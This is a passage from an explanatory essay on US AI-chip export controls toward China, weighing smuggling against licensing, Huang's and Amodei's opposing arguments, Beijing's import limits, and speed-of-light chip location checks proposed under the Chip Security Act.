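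The best evidence for this view is that smuggled chips may make up a third of the computing power inside China. BIS also has few staff and old technology. The administration has asked for $450 million for the agency in fiscal 2027, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) says even that wouldn't fully close the gap in its resources.

But enforcement can only stop what the rules forbid, and Chinese companies got most of their computing power lawfully or by routes that most lawyers thought were lawful. If the authorities had stopped every chip smuggled by the end of 2025 and buyers had found no substitutes, Chinese companies would have had 2.2 million H100e of computing power available instead of 2.9 million, about a quarter less. Nvidia sold China about a million H20s in 2024 alone. CSIS reports that hardly anyone smuggled chips on a large scale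 while the A800 and H800 were on sale, because those lawful chips were good enough.

Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Trump administration authorised shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures reported in *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială*. That is almost twice the 466,000 chips that Epoch AI estimates smugglers brought in over two years, though Beijing kept out most of the licensed H200s. If the main concern is China's total computing power, licensing policy therefore matters more than smuggling. Enforcement matters more for the military aim, because an organisation that could never get a licence can obtain Nvidia's best chips only through smugglers.

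### The case that they backfire

In May 2025 Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang called the controls "a failure". He said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had dropped from 95% to 50% since the start of the Biden administration and that the restrictions had given Chinese companies energy and government support, according to TRT World's *US export controls on AI chips to China are 'a failure'*. In an interview a year later, he said Huawei was "flourishing in our absence" and exporting its technology, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. In December 2026 he told Congress that some limits are necessary for national security, but that banning all sales would hand leadership in AI infrastructure to China. He argues that Chinese developers would depend on American technology if they bought American chips.

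Some of the facts support him. Huawei's shipments have nearly doubled in a year, DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips, and Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are shifting their 2027 budgets towards Chinese suppliers. The software shift may be Nvidia's most lasting loss, because a developer that has rewritten its code for Huawei's chips has less reason to come back, even if the US later lifts every restriction.

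At the moment, though, Huawei is limited by supply. SMIC's factories already run at 98% of capacity, and Huawei can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, it would reach only about 11%. Huawei already sells everything it can make, so it gains little from another customer. It can raise its prices and invest the money, which might help it several years from now.

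Amodei rejects the idea of making China dependent on US chips. In The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), he argues that China will build its own chip industry "one way or another", but that this will take many years and selling it chips in the meantime gives it a big boost. CFR estimates that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Huang is probably right that Chinese developers would buy the chips. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects them to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years. But they want the chips to build better models, which supports Amodei's case as much as Huang's.

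The cost to Nvidia has been small so far. The share of its revenue that came from customers headquartered in China fell from 20% in fiscal 2024 to 9% in fiscal 2026, but its total revenue more than tripled. When Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, the chips it can't sell in China go to customers elsewhere. The controls could cost Nvidia more if demand elsewhere weakens. Other American suppliers didn't have enough other customers to replace their lost Chinese sales, which may explain the damage that Crosignani and colleagues found.

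Huang also has a strong commercial interest in the argument. He has valued the closed Chinese market at $50 billion, and some of his claims fit poorly with the facts or with each other. In May 2026 he said China "obviously" had all the chips it needed, a few months after Chinese companies had ordered 2 million H200s. If he were right, lifting the controls would bring Nvidia few sales and give the United States little influence. Louis-Vincent Gave, who runs the financial firm Gavekal, compared Nvidia's strategy to a drug dealer's. Huang's interest doesn't make his argument wrong, and Amodei has an interest too, because Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers who would use the chips.

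### The part that Beijing plays

For some chips, American policy no longer determines how many China gets, though both sides of this dispute tend to assume it does. Beijing has kept out most of the H200s that Washington licensed. Letting in the roughly 600,000 waiting in Hong Kong in November would have added about a third to the computing power inside China at the end of 2025.

Beijing's own limits on American chips weaken Huang's case, because Beijing might keep them even if Washington lifted every restriction. They also weaken Miller's case, because they cause some of the shortage that he attributes to the US controls. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race* notes that Chinese policymakers have an incentive to build a chip supply that needs no foreign technology, and they can't do that if China's largest companies keep buying from Nvidia.

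But China can only refuse chips that the US allows it to buy. The US has never allowed B300 sales to China, and the price of smuggled ones shows that Chinese companies want them badly. Chinese officials might well let in a chip that good for the few developers they most want to help, as they did with some H200s in August. American policy may also have led to the Chinese policy. A scholar who advises the Chinese government on AI told The Straits Times that he would rather treat the American curbs as "a window period to grow ourselves". Tan Kong Yam, an economist in Singapore, concluded that China can't depend on the goodwill of an American executive.

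### What location checks would change

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way to confirm their location before export. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had reached an unauthorized location.

The most practical way to check a chip's location relies on the speed of light. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key that only it holds, and the server times the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Singapore gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds to reply, and a smuggler could lengthen that time but not shorten it.

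Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective and cheap, and think BIS could have it working in about a year. It can't locate a chip that is in a box or switched off, and a smuggled chip might never respond. An owner whose chips don't respond would at least have to explain why, which should narrow the search for inspectors. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest asking owners to send back a few randomly chosen chips at short notice. A company that had filled a warehouse with dummy servers, as prosecutors say the Supermicro defendants did, couldn't comply.

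These checks can be useful even if smugglers sometimes beat them, because fewer chips reach China when cheating becomes more expensive. They would also give researchers their first count of missing chips that doesn't depend on journalists or guesses about detection rates.

Location checks would not affect most of the other ways Chinese companies get computing power. A chip rented in Malaysia is where its owner says it is, a licensed H200 is allowed to be in China, and Huawei's chips would not be covered. The checks also would not easily reach the hundreds of thousands of chips already smuggled. Another bill, the MATCH Act, would target Chinese chip production by pressing allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their own limits on sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Warren told the December hearing that Huang had successfully lobbied to remove new limits on chip sales from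 the previous year's defence bill, and that she and her colleagues were trying again.
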